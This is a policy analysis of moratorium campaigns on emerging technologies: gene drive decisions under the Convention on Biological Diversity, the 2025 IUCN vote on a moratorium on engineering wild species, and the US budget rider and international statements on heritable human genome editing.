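A gene drive release is hard to reverse because carriers keep producing more carriers. A trial of sterile mosquitoes ends when the insects die, but undoing a gene drive release would require catching every carrier, including any that had crossed a border. Researchers have proposed a second drive that would overwrite the first, but that would be another release, and it would not bring back a population that had already crashed. Some newer designs lose strength after a few generations, which would make a small trial more likely to stay small. With the standard design, a field trial carries much of the risk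 of full deployment, so it matters a great deal whether a moratorium covers trials.

### The demand at COP13 in 2016

*Synthetic Biology and the CBD* (2016), a brief for COP13 by the International Civil Society Working Group on Synthetic Biology, described the convention as the only international body addressing the governance of synthetic biology, the wider field that includes engineered gene drives. The group's members included Friends of the Earth and ETC Group, which campaigns against several new technologies. Campaigners also liked the convention's record on "terminator" crops, which are engineered to produce sterile seed. In 2000 its parties had recommended that governments not approve field tests of these crops until scientific data could justify the tests. Campaigners called that a de facto moratorium. Nobody has sold such seed since, although the seed company Monsanto had already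 promised in 1999 not to.

When COP13 opened in Cancún, the CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, called for a moratorium on the development of gene drives, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–17 December 2016* (2016). More than 160 organisations signed a joint call for a moratorium on both development and release. The joint call was broader than Heyns's proposal on autonomous weapons or the 2015 request on germline editing, neither of which covered laboratory research. The moratorium would have stopped the experiments of the scientists who understood the risks best, and few of them supported it.

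The parties adopted something much milder. In 2014 the Convention on Biological Diversity had urged them to take a precautionary approach to the threats that synthetic biology posed to biodiversity. In their COP13 decision, *Synthetic biology*, they reaffirmed this and noted that it could also apply to some organisms containing gene drives. This wording left each government to judge which gene drives called for precaution, and the decision did not require anyone to stop work.

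Campaigners disagreed about how bad the outcome was. Zundel (2016), writing for ETC Group, announced that countries had made progress on oversight and had warned against a risky "genetic extinction" technology. Friends of the Earth International's *COP fails to rise to the challenge of protecting biodiversity* was gloomier, blaming countries that favour genetically modified crops for what it called a severe attack on the precautionary principle. The gloomier account fits the wording on gene drives better, since the parties had only noted that an existing request might apply.

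### The coalitions

Supporters of gene drive research were well funded. Target Malaria, which works with African institutes on gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes, gets most of its money from the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. In 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a $65 million programme on gene editing, including ways to control and reverse gene drives. In December 2017 campaigners released emails showing that the Gates Foundation had paid a public relations firm, Emerging Ag, $1.6 million for work that included recruiting scientists for the CBD's online consultation. Campaigners called this covert lobbying. They had also organised their own side for the consultation, but with far less money and without hiding their aims. In 2018 the CBD's parties adopted a procedure for disclosing conflicts of interest on expert groups.

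African governments mattered most to the outcome, because they could say that their own citizens stood to benefit. In 2018 an African Union panel on emerging technologies recommended that governments invest in gene drives against malaria, and at the CBD the African Group opposed a blanket halt. But farmers' and environmental groups in Burkina Faso objected that villagers would bear the risks of an experiment designed abroad. Target Malaria was preparing its first releases of modified mosquitoes there, though these did not carry gene drives.

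Peasant organisations joined the call for a moratorium in October 2018. La Via Campesina, which represents small farmers around the world, and about 200 other organisations and food movement leaders feared that companies would use gene drives on farm pests and weeds and so gain more control over seeds and land. Indigenous organisations objected on somewhat different grounds. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity later explained in *Agenda Item 5. Synthetic biology* (2026) that many wild species are sacred to Indigenous peoples, and that little is known about how engineered organisms would affect native ones. The forum has also pressed for Indigenous participation in all the CBD's work. A government could give Indigenous peoples a right to consent without accepting a moratorium, so their demand was easier to accommodate than the peasant organisations'.

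Countries that export modified crops, such as Brazil and Argentina, generally resisted new CBD scrutiny of biotechnology because precautionary wording written for one kind of modified organism might later affect trade in others. They had no plans to put gene drives in their own soya. The United States, the largest producer of modified crops and home to many gene drive laboratories, has never joined the CBD. Its officials attend as observers, and a CBD moratorium would not have applied to American researchers at home.

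### The bargaining at COP14

The CBD's scientific advisers met in Montreal in July 2018 to prepare a draft for COP14, and sent on a paragraph with competing phrases in square brackets. In one version, governments would take a precautionary approach "with regard to" the release of gene drive organisms, including experimental release. In the other, they would also "refrain from" it. The second version would have halted release with no stated end, but not laboratory work. The draft therefore already left out a halt on development, the broadest part of what campaigners had demanded in 2016.

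At COP14 in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, Bolivia and other governments wanted to keep "refrain from". The African Group and others objected, which was enough to block the phrase under the consensus rule. Supporters of a halt could also have blocked a weaker text, but that would have left only the mild wording of 2016. Negotiators replaced the choice between the two phrases with a list of conditions, and the parties adopted the result as decision 14/19 on 29 November.

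The decision asks governments to apply a precautionary approach and to "only consider" introducing organisms with engineered gene drives into the environment when three conditions are met. The decision expressly covers experimental releases and releases for research.

| Condition | Words that limit it |
|---|---|
| Scientifically sound risk assessments, made case by case | None |
| Measures in place to avoid or minimise harm | "as appropriate" |
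| Consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who may be affected | "where appropriate"; consent "sought or obtained"; subject to national circumstances and legislation |

### Two readings of decision 14/19

Grens reported in *No Ban on Gene Drives* that some people saw the decision as a go-ahead for releases and others as restrictive. Jim Thomas of ETC Group called it "a very cautionary and concerned decision". Campaigners argued that no developer could meet the conditions at the time, so a government that took them seriously would allow no releases. Researchers pointed out that the parties had rejected a moratorium and adopted case-by-case assessment, which is how most countries already regulated modified organisms.

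The text partly supports the campaigners' reading. The conditions apply before a government may consider a release, and they cover small trials, which many people would expect a research-friendly decision to exempt. Elsewhere in the decision, the parties also recognised that research and analysis were needed before anyone considered releasing these organisms. The structure resembles that of the terminator recommendation of 2000, since "not until" and "only when" mean much the same.

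But the reading is wrong about who decides when the halt ends. In the terminator case, governments were to wait for data that would justify testing the technology. Under decision 14/19, a developer can assess the risks of its own mosquito, show its safety measures and consult the affected villages. The national regulator can then approve that release while every other gene drive remains on hold. This is a licensing rule, and it had the same effect as a moratorium in 2018 because nobody had an application ready. That effect would end for each project as it became ready.

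Campaigners overstated the consent condition most. According to the CBD Alliance's *Target 17* (2022), the decision requires that consent for gene drive organisms be "discussed and obtained at global level". A global requirement would make sense for an organism that can cross borders, but the parties did not adopt one. Their condition concerns the communities that a release might affect, and because the wording is "sought or obtained", a developer who asks and is refused has arguably complied.

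Researchers can also read too much into the decision, in which the parties neither approved any release nor promised that a project meeting the conditions would go ahead. A government could refuse every application without contradicting the text. The decision also strengthens the case of people who object to a trial, because they can cite a text that their own government accepted. But neither side would have much hope of relying on it in court, because CBD decisions of this kind are non-binding and "calls upon" is one of the weaker verbs in UN drafting.

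The researchers' reading is more accurate about what the decision permits, though the campaigners' reading better described its immediate effect. Decision 14/19 set no date and created no body to lift a halt, so campaigners had nothing to defend or extend when the first applications came.

### The European Parliament's call

Campaigners had more success in the European Parliament. On 16 January 2020 it adopted a resolution on the EU's position for COP15, the next meeting of the CBD's parties. It asked the Commission, the EU's executive, and the member states to call at COP15 for a global moratorium on releasing gene drive organisms into nature, including in field trials. The Parliament said the moratorium was needed to prevent premature release and to uphold the precautionary principle, which is part of the EU treaties.

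This was the bracketed "refrain from" language of 2018, now called a moratorium. It did not cover laboratory research, so European scientists could support it without giving up their work. It explicitly included field trials, so a developer could not avoid it by calling a release an experiment. The text set no end date and no criteria for lifting it.

The Parliament returned to the subject on 9 June 2021 in its resolution on the EU's biodiversity strategy, and was more specific about what was missing. It wanted guidance on risk assessment, a monitoring framework, clear global governance, and effective ways to control and reverse the effects of a release. It concluded that no releases of engineered gene drive organisms should be allowed, even for conservation. The Parliament did not present the list as conditions for lifting a moratorium, but it could serve that purpose. The requirement to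 be able to reverse a release would be the hardest to meet.

MEPs adopted the 2021 resolution by 515 votes to 90, with 86 abstentions. The resolution ran to many pages on farming, forests, fishing and nature restoration, and few members would have voted against all of that because of one paragraph on gene drives. The total therefore doesn't measure support for a gene drive moratorium. MEPs also risked little, since neither resolution was binding and no European company was about to release a gene drive.

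Under its agreement with the Parliament, the Commission must report within three months on what it has done about requests in a resolution, including those it has not followed. It did not adopt the moratorium as EU policy. EU law already treats a gene drive organism as a genetically modified organism, which nobody may release, even for a trial, until a national authority has approved the release on the basis of an environmental risk assessment. The Commission therefore saw the remaining work as making sure that assessors knew what to look for. In 2018 it had asked the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on modified organisms, whether existing guidelines were adequate for insects with gene drives. The agency replied in November 2020 that they were an adequate starting point but needed additions on several subjects, including environmental risk and monitoring after release.

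The Commission's licensing system would protect the EU from releases by its own developers, whereas the Parliament wanted to stop releases elsewhere, including in countries with weaker regulators. EU rules would be of little use against a gene drive that spread from a neighbouring country. But most proposed releases were in Africa, and an EU demand to halt them would have put European governments in open conflict with African ones over malaria.

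The pandemic delayed COP15 until December 2022, when the EU's negotiators in Montreal joined the consensus on a synthetic biology decision without a moratorium. The main argument was over horizon scanning, a regular search for new developments that may need attention. According to Third World Network, a Malaysia-based campaign group that follows the talks, the parties compromised by running the process for the two years between meetings and then reviewing whether to extend it. COP15 also adopted a global biodiversity framework for 2030. *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals* (2025), a review by staff of the seed and chemicals company BASF, points out that the framework has a biosafety target. The target does not call for a halt on any technology.

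### From a moratorium to guidance: COP16 in 2024

After 2018, the most concrete work on gene drives addressed the first condition of decision 14/19. The parties to the Cartagena Protocol, the CBD's treaty on modified organisms, set up an expert group in 2022 to write guidance on assessing the risks of engineered gene drives. They welcomed the guidance in 2024 at a meeting in Cali, Colombia, held together with COP16. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a coalition of research organisations, was pleased that the guidance was voluntary and kept to case-by-case assessment.

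The guidance makes a future release easier to assess and, in that sense, easier to approve. Regulators in countries with few specialists now have a method for examining applications; previously, the lack of one was a reason to refuse. Opponents of release can also use the guidance as a standard for criticising weak assessments. But it does not set an acceptable level of risk, and because it is voluntary, a government can approve a release without following it.

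Campaigners did worse in the synthetic biology talks in Cali. The expert group created at COP15 had examined several priority topics, including gene drives against diseases and invasive species, insects engineered to limit their own numbers, and self-spreading vaccines for wildlife. According to Third World Network, proposals for in-depth assessments of such topics met strong opposition, and the parties dropped them in a compromise. Instead, they ordered an action plan on capacity-building, technology transfer and knowledge-sharing. Developing countries had good reasons to want that plan, whatever they thought of gene drives. The plan also shifted the CBD's attention from whether to release a technology to how more countries could acquire it.

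National governments could still stop a project on their own. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's military government ordered Target Malaria to end its work there, soon after the project had released modified mosquitoes that did not carry a gene drive. The order went much further than anything the CBD had agreed, although African governments had done the most to prevent a global halt. Two months later, members of the conservation body IUCN rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*.

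### COP17 in Yerevan

The CBD's scientific advisers met again in Nairobi from 27 July to 1 August 2026 to prepare the next decision. Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) urged them to focus the action plan on assessment, governance and regulation, with attention to who pays for damage. In *CBD SBSTTA-28*, Target Malaria described science-based, case-by-case assessment as the consistent theme of the week, while delegates still disagreed about precaution and horizon scanning. The advisers ran out of time, and Third World Network noted that the draft went to Yerevan "heavily bracketed".

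The Convention on Biological Diversity's draft, *Synthetic biology* (2026), included a precautionary paragraph that was entirely in brackets, with more brackets inside it. The disputes included whether to "remind" or "urge" the parties to take a precautionary approach, and whether to add "and science-based". Reminding a government implies that it has already agreed to something, whereas urging asks it to act. In these talks, "science-based" is the term used by those who want approval to depend on evidence of harm. Campaigners suspect that it weakens precaution, which is meant for cases where the evidence is incomplete.

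The paragraph was broader in scope than decision 14/19, since it applied to research, development and innovation as well as to releases and use, and covered all of synthetic biology. But it attached no conditions to any of these. The draft's fourteen operative paragraphs did not mention gene drives. The proposed subjects for a new expert group were artificial intelligence, uses in conservation and methods for assessing impacts, and a rival paragraph would have created no group. Unbracketed guidance in the annexed action plan called for both a precautionary approach and a "science-based and case-by-case" one, but the plan's actions were voluntary.

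COP17 opened in Yerevan, Armenia, on 19 October 2026. Its main business was the first global review of progress towards the 2030 biodiversity targets. It also adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on risk assessment of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The release does not include the text of either decision, so it does not show whether the precautionary paragraph was kept and, if so, which verb it uses.

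The outcome of the dispute over the brackets probably makes little difference for gene drives. Even with "urges", the paragraph would have been a general request with no conditions for release. If the parties deleted it, the 2018 conditions would still stand, because the draft cited decision 14/19 and proposed no change to it. The Nairobi draft also asked the secretariat for a stocktake of all the CBD's work on synthetic biology since 2010, in time for COP19. COP18 is due in Ecuador in 2028, so on the usual two-year cycle governments would consider the stocktake in 2030, fourteen years after the call for a moratorium in Cancún.

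## The 2025 IUCN vote on genetically engineered wild species

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), best known for its Red List of threatened species, decides by majority, whereas a single objection could block a moratorium on gene drives in the CBD. IUCN members meet in a congress about every four years. At the October 2025 congress in Abu Dhabi, they voted on two motions about synthetic biology. Motion 087, a policy for assessing uses of the technology case by case, passed with 88% of the vote. Motion 133, which called for a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species, failed by one vote.

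### How IUCN votes

Governments and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) both vote at IUCN. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025) lists 92 states, over 110 government agencies, 32 subnational governments, 1,143 national NGOs, 99 international NGOs and 39 Indigenous peoples' organisations as members, plus affiliates, which cannot vote. The government members form one chamber, and NGOs and Indigenous organisations form the other. A motion needs a majority in both, according to the Comité français de l'UICN's *Congres mondial de l'Union internationale pour la conservation de la nature* (2025). A state has up to three votes, an international NGO two and a national NGO one. Abstentions do not count as votes cast.

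Either chamber can therefore stop a motion that most members want. If NGOs backed a text by 600 votes to 400 and governments opposed it by 76 to 75, it would fail despite having 675 votes in favour and 476 against.

Motions that pass become either resolutions, which are addressed to IUCN itself, or recommendations, which are addressed to governments and other outsiders. Neither is binding, but both matter because governments, funders and conservation charities look to IUCN for standards. Members settle most motions in an electronic vote before the congress. In 2025 they left 40 for debate in Abu Dhabi, according to IUCN's account of the first round of voting (2025), including both motions on synthetic biology.

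### From the 2004 moratorium to a policy

At the 2004 congress in Bangkok, IUCN members had already adopted a moratorium resolution, Resolution 3.007, which called for a halt to further releases of genetically modified organisms until someone could show beyond reasonable doubt that they were safe for biodiversity and for human and animal health. It covered farm crops as well as wild species, so it was much broader than Motion 133. It had little visible effect. Farmers planted about 81 million hectares of modified crops in 2004 and about 190 million in 2019.

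In 2016, in Hawaii, members adopted Resolution 6.086, which called for an IUCN policy on synthetic biology and conservation. It also barred IUCN's staff and expert commissions from supporting or endorsing gene drive research, including field trials, until they had assessed the implications. This moratorium bound only IUCN and ended when IUCN published its assessment in 2019. Resolution 7.123 then set out how IUCN would write the policy. IUCN dates the resolution to 2020, although the pandemic delayed the congress in Marseille until September 2021.

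The most likely reason for the change between 2004 and 2025 is that conservationists' interests had changed. In 2004 the debate over modified organisms was mostly about crops, which many conservationists saw as a threat from industrial farming. By 2025 some conservation organisations wanted to use genetic engineering themselves, to restore lost genetic diversity in endangered species or to remove invasive species, so a moratorium would have restricted some of the people voting on it.

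### Two motions on one agenda

The policy that became Motion 087 took four years to write. IUCN trained representatives of 15 member organisations in synthetic biology, and they produced 80 recommendations after a week of deliberation. A working group then drafted the policy, and two rounds of review drew more than 800 comments, according to IUCN (2025). The German environment ministry and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation paid for the work. The policy sets out how members should decide whether, when and under what conditions to allow a use of synthetic biology. It includes the principle that Indigenous peoples should give free, prior and informed consent.

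POLLINIS, a French NGO that campaigns for bees and other pollinators, submitted Motion 133 in April 2025. Its seven co-sponsors came from Canada, Benin, Germany, Switzerland, Pakistan and the Amazon basin, and all eight sponsors were NGOs or Indigenous organisations. In a memorandum with the motion, *A moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems*, the sponsors presented the moratorium as a complement to the policy. They argued that case-by-case assessment fails in wild ecosystems because models miss cumulative effects and because nobody can retrieve an organism that has spread.

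The argument about retrieval is strong for gene drives and for self-spreading vaccines, which pass from one wild animal to another. It is weaker for a disease-resistant tree, because the tree spreads slowly and foresters could fell it. By grouping all three together, the sponsors asked members who feared gene drives to vote against the tree as well.

### What the amendments gave away

The motion changed a great deal before the vote. IUCN's record, *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), lists five drafts between 8 and 14 October from a contact group, a negotiating session open to interested members. IUCN posted the plenary text early on 15 October, the day of the vote.

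As submitted, the motion explicitly called for a moratorium. In the plenary text, the word appeared only in the original title and in the name of the 2004 resolution. The first paragraph of the decision instead asked members to "only consider" releases that did not involve modified wild organisms "capable of replication and transmission in natural ecosystems". It ruled out gene drive organisms, modified microbial communities and spreading genetic material to silence genes. The request would apply "until the IUCN World Conservation Congress formally votes to decide otherwise".

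The proposal was still a moratorium. It covered releases, allowed contained research to continue, and would have ended when members voted to lift it, which on the usual timetable could not have happened before 2029. It is easy to verify that a vote has taken place, which avoids one of the problems Finke found with end conditions based on scientific progress. But the proposal did not tie the vote to any evidence of safety, so members could not tell what research would be enough to end the moratorium.

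The negotiators had also accepted a sentence that hurt the sponsors' case. The plenary text noted that the CBD's protocol on modified organisms and World Health Organization guidance "already provide a framework for assessing and managing potential risks", whereas the memorandum described international frameworks as inadequate for these technologies. Opponents could therefore ask why IUCN needed a halt.

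Members still had to vote on five further amendments, which appear to be the five passages marked as options in the plenary text.

| Passage | Without the amendment | With the amendment | What the sponsors gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | A "moratorium" on genetically engineering wild species | "Precautionary deferment" of their release | The name, and any suggestion that laboratory work should stop |
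| Benefits | No statement of benefits | Recognition of potential benefits for conservation, public health and climate adaptation | A preamble that listed only dangers |
| Research | Research may continue if it involves no release | The same, "until robust risk assessment frameworks are developed for this particular use" | An open-ended objection to release |
| Other goals | No mention | Conservation is linked with health, food security and poverty, and new tools may help | The position that conservation values should decide alone |
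| Ethics | Engineering wild species "is not compatible" with conservation values | Members disagree about whether it is compatible | The main moral claim |

The change to the ethics passage hurt the sponsors most because it presented their reason for the moratorium as one opinion among several. The change to the research passage added a second condition for ending the moratorium, but the plenary text did not cover what would happen if the frameworks were ready before the congress voted. The new title made the least substantive difference, since a deferment that lasts until a vote is still a moratorium.

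All five amendments passed, but the motion failed. Support for the amendments did not guarantee support for the final text, because members who opposed a halt had good reason to soften one that might pass. Members never voted on the unamended version, so the number of votes the changes gained is unknown. The amendments left the operative request unchanged, so members who objected to halting releases still had the same objection. At COP14, negotiators had replaced the halt with conditions for release, and the parties adopted that text.

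Some people may also have missed the new title. IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025) still lists the motion as "A moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems", and both sides continued to call it a moratorium.

### The last day on the floor

Much of the debate on 15 October concerned procedure. Minderoo, an Australian philanthropic foundation, argued that the motion conflicted with IUCN's statutes because it contradicted obligations under CBD decision 14/19. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, four organisations disputed this, including the co-sponsors Nature Canada, Pro Natura and Deutscher Naturschutzring. Their argument was stronger, since decision 14/19 leaves a government free to refuse every release.

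The president suggested sending the question to the committee that handles resolutions. Before that could happen, the Wildlife Conservation Society (WCS), a large American organisation that favoured the policy, asked for a vote to close the debate, and members narrowly agreed. They then approved the five amendments one by one and rejected the amended motion.

*IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), by Beyond GM, a British group that supported the moratorium, reported that the motion failed by one vote. Revive & Restore, an American organisation that opposed the moratorium and funds genetic rescue of endangered species, also called the defeat narrow, and the Comité français de l'UICN described the members as very divided. None of the three said which chamber the motion failed in or gave a count for each chamber.

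The sponsors' best next step depends on which chamber stopped the motion. If governments stopped it, winning over more NGOs would not help. If NGOs stopped it, the sponsors lost among the organisations most likely to agree with them, and a single national NGO could have changed the result. The sponsors' make-up suggests that their support was stronger among NGOs, but the large conservation NGOs were mostly unenthusiastic, so the motion could plausibly have failed in either chamber.

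A one-vote margin also makes almost any explanation look decisive. A different title, a narrower list of organisms or one delegate's absence could each have changed the outcome.

### How the policy drew off cautious votes

Members had adopted Motion 087 the day before, on 14 October. They rejected one amendment to it and accepted another (IUCN, *6th Sitting vote results*, 2025). According to IUCN, most conservationists had been undecided about using synthetic biology in conservation, while small shares supported or opposed it.

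An undecided member could see the policy as the cautious choice because it required scrutiny and consent and did not commit anyone to a release. After voting for it on Tuesday, the member could reject the moratorium on Wednesday without appearing careless about risk. If Motion 133 had been the only text on the agenda, the same member would have had to choose between a moratorium and no position at all.

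If the same members voted on both motions, and support in the chamber where Motion 133 failed was 88% for the policy and 50% for the moratorium, then between 38% and 50% of the votes there came from members who backed the policy but rejected the moratorium. At least 38% came from members who backed both, and at most 12% from members who backed only the moratorium. Turnout and the split between chambers would change these figures, but the group that accepted regulation and rejected a halt was clearly large.

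The overlap also supports the sponsors' claim that the two motions were compatible, since more than a third of the votes in that chamber would have come from people who saw no conflict between them. The contact group had discussed reconciling the motions and chose to keep them separate. Merging them might have added a limited halt, perhaps only for gene drives, to a policy that nearly everyone supported. It might also have put the whole policy at risk, and the people who had spent four years on it had little reason to accept that risk.

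IUCN had been working towards the policy since 2016, and the moratorium's sponsors drafted Motion 133 in response to it, so IUCN did not write the policy to defeat the moratorium. But a rival text can take votes from a moratorium even without that aim, and this one was better prepared and more widely consulted on. Members also considered it before Motion 133.

### The campaigns and their readings of the result

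Both sides organised before the congress. More than 90 NGOs backed the moratorium, according to *No "Undo Button" for Nature* (2025), a press release from the European campaign group Save Our Seeds. In August, an ethics working group of IUCN's French committee endorsed it in *Support for motion 133* (2025), arguing that it kept IUCN faithful to its founding values. More than 100 scientists signed an open letter urging IUCN not to rule out gene editing, and more than 100 scientists and conservation experts signed another in favour of the moratorium. The letters show that experts disagreed, but not how most specialists would have voted.

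Revive & Restore sent staff to Abu Dhabi, and in *Innovation Wins* (2025) it described the defeat of Motion 133 as "mission critical" for its own and its partners' work. It said advocates had tried to make sure every voting delegate understood the stakes. Malick Shahbaz Ahmed of the Sungi Development Foundation, a Pakistani co-sponsor of the motion, complained that "a few well-resourced technology developers" had shaped IUCN's agenda. Developers did lobby hard, but IUCN members had asked for the policy in 2016 and 2021, and the consultation was open to both sides.

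British votes suggest that support for the policy went well beyond biotechnology advocates. Beyond GM found that 17 of the 19 British-based members voting on Motion 087 supported it. This 89% share is almost exactly the same as the overall share. Supporters included the environment ministry, the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, WWF UK and several zoos.

The Coordinator of Indigenous Organizations of the Amazon River Basin, a co-sponsor, and Wise Ancestors wanted consultation rules and control over data in place before anyone considered research applications, Grist reported. The new policy met part of that demand by including free, prior and informed consent. This may have made the moratorium less necessary for organisations mainly worried about consent.

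After the vote, campaigners on both sides treated the policy as an endorsement. Revive & Restore called it a mandate to scale up innovative approaches responsibly, and Beyond GM called it a "global green light" for the biotechnology industry. Neither description fits, because IUCN said the policy should not be read as supporting or opposing synthetic biology. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2025) was more accurate, welcoming the result but calling it "not a blanket endorsement". WCS said it had sought to balance enabling innovation with avoiding undue risk.

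Beyond GM has a better point about how people will use the policy. A developer applying for a permit can now cite an IUCN framework, and a regulator that has never handled such an application may find that reassuring. Opponents can cite the same framework when a developer skips consultation or offers thin evidence. With one more vote, they would have had a stronger text to cite, though not a binding one.

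Members continued to argue after the defeat. Nature Canada, one of the co-sponsors, released a report on genetic engineering in conservation during COP17 in October 2026. *Should Conservationists Play God?* (VanTorre, 2026) presented the report as an examination of the arguments for and against, a more open approach than the proposal Nature Canada had put to IUCN's members a year earlier.

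## Heritable human genome editing: a US spending clause that passed and a global moratorium that did not

Since December 2015 it has been illegal in the United States to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. Congress imposed this binding halt, of the kind gene drive campaigners failed to win from the CBD and IUCN, through a rider on the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. Over the same period, scientists, parliamentarians and medical societies asked several times for an international moratorium on the same activity. They did not get one, although nearly everyone they asked agreed that making gene-edited babies would be irresponsible for now.

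### How the rider works

Anyone in the United States who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people must first apply to the FDA, which claims authority over modified embryos on this basis. A trial can normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency puts it on hold. A clause that only stopped the FDA from reviewing applications could therefore have allowed trials to go ahead, because unreviewed applications would have taken effect after 30 days.

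The version in *119th Congress Public Law 37*, the spending law for the 2026 budget year, avoids this problem. It bars the FDA from spending money to notify an applicant or "otherwise acknowledge receipt" of an application for research in which someone intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo "to include a heritable genetic modification". The law treats any such application as not received, so the 30 days never start.

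Older law forbids testing an unapproved product on people without the FDA's permission, and the rider removes the only way to get that permission. The rider does not itself make it an offence to edit an embryo. The agency can still investigate and take action against people who go ahead without permission, according to the FDA's *Advisory on Legal Restrictions on the Use of Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques*.

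The rider does not cover laboratory research, because scientists who edit embryos without transferring them to a womb need no FDA permission. The Dickey-Wicker amendment, a separate rider dating from 1996, bars federal funding for that work because it creates or destroys embryos. Companies, charities and universities can still fund it.

### How it entered the budget

In April 2015 Chinese researchers reported that they had edited human embryos that could not have developed into babies. Two months later a House spending bill included a clause to stop the FDA from evaluating products involving embryo editing for use in people. Reardon (2015), in *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*, noted that the same bill would also have required the FDA to set up a committee, including religious experts, to review a forthcoming report on embryos with three genetic parents.

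The clause came from Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, and anti-abortion groups had their own reasons to support it. The Charlotte Lozier Institute's *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation* described it as the only new pro-life item in that year's budget package and said it filled a gap left by the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which did not affect private research. The House passed the package by 316 votes to 113 and the Senate by 65 to 33, and the president signed it on 18 December 2015. But a member who disliked the clause would have had to vote against funding most of the government to oppose it.

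The first moratorium on heritable editing passed without a vote of its own. Its backers did not have to persuade a majority that a halt was right, because they had one well-placed sponsor and the chamber was focused on more pressing issues.

### The attempt to drop it in 2019

The rider expires with each spending law, and research institutions soon lobbied against renewing it unchanged. In 2016 Oregon Health & Science University asked Congress to remove or modify the wording, according to The Scientist's *Bill Banning Mitochondrial Replacement Therapy Considered*, but Congress kept it in the next budgets.

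Scientists and ethicists who opposed the rider had their best chance to end it in May 2019, when a subcommittee of the newly Democratic House left it out of its draft spending bill. They argued that the FDA would review embryo-editing requests as it reviews any other new therapy, Scientific American reported. The Center for Genetics and Society, a California group that opposes heritable editing, replied in *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification* (2019) that the rider had brought US law closer to that of most other countries with large biotechnology industries.

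The draft stood for two weeks, until the full Appropriations Committee accepted by voice vote an amendment from Aderholt to restore the rider on 4 June, according to Wagner in *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*. The committee's Democratic chair, Nita Lowey, said she supported it reluctantly. Some Democrats who had criticised the lack of debate in 2015 now said that Congress should debate the ethics, but separately from the budget.

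Timing and procedure both helped Aderholt. A Chinese scientist had announced the first gene-edited babies only six months earlier, so removing the rider in 2019 could look like permission for more of them. Most moratorium bills die because their supporters have to find the time and votes to pass them, but once a rider is in the budget, its opponents have to find the time and votes to remove it.

### Where the rider stands in late 2026

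The 2026 budget law took effect on 12 November 2025 and funded the FDA for the full year (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Before it ran out, the president signed a stopgap law on 2 September 2026 that funds agencies until 11 December (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). The stopgap money carries the same conditions as the 2026 laws (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Section by Section*), so the rider still applies.

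The House has also kept the clause in its bill for the full 2027 budget year, which passed by 213 votes to 210 on 4 June 2026 and went to the Senate, according to LegiScan's *US HB8646* (2026). The bill covers all farm and food spending, so the narrow margin is not a sign of a fight over embryos. The clause now attracts so little notice that *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, a 2026 commentary by FDA lawyers Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, suggested it might be a step towards tighter limits, although Congress had been passing it for ten years.

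### Europe's treaty ban and the 2015 summit

Europe had a much older prohibition. The Oviedo Convention, a bioethics treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1997, allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes. Under Article 13, the aim must also not be "to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". The ban has no end date and binds the roughly 30 states that have ratified the convention. Britain and Germany never signed it, though both restrict embryo editing under their own laws.

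In October 2017 the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, asked the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, to urge the remaining states to ratify. It wanted states that did not ratify to at least ban establishing a pregnancy with edited embryos or reproductive cells. The Assembly also called for a public debate and an assessment by the Council's bioethics committee.

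The ministers replied in 2018 by pointing to the convention and to the work their bioethics committee was already doing, and announced no new legal measure. The committee later re-examined Article 13 and concluded that there was no case for changing it, but agreed to clarify how it applies to research. The Assembly got the review it had asked for, but states outside the convention did not join, and the ministers could not have forced them to.

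In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit on gene editing in Washington. Its organisers concluded that heritable editing would be "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus", according to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* They avoided the word "moratorium". UNESCO's bioethics committee used the word in a recommendation the same year, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, but neither statement was binding.

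Such conditional statements can turn into permission without anyone changing their mind. The German Ethics Council described such a shift, from treating heritable editing as impermissible while the risks were unknown to treating it as permissible once they were known. A 2017 report by the US National Academies moved in that direction. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, it suggested that heritable editing might one day be acceptable for certain serious diseases and called for neither a moratorium nor a ban.

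### The births of 2018 and the proposal of 2019

In November 2018, as scientists gathered in Hong Kong for a second summit, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He said he had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen spot, to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Other scientists condemned the experiment, partly because simple and safe ways to keep a baby from catching HIV already exist. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

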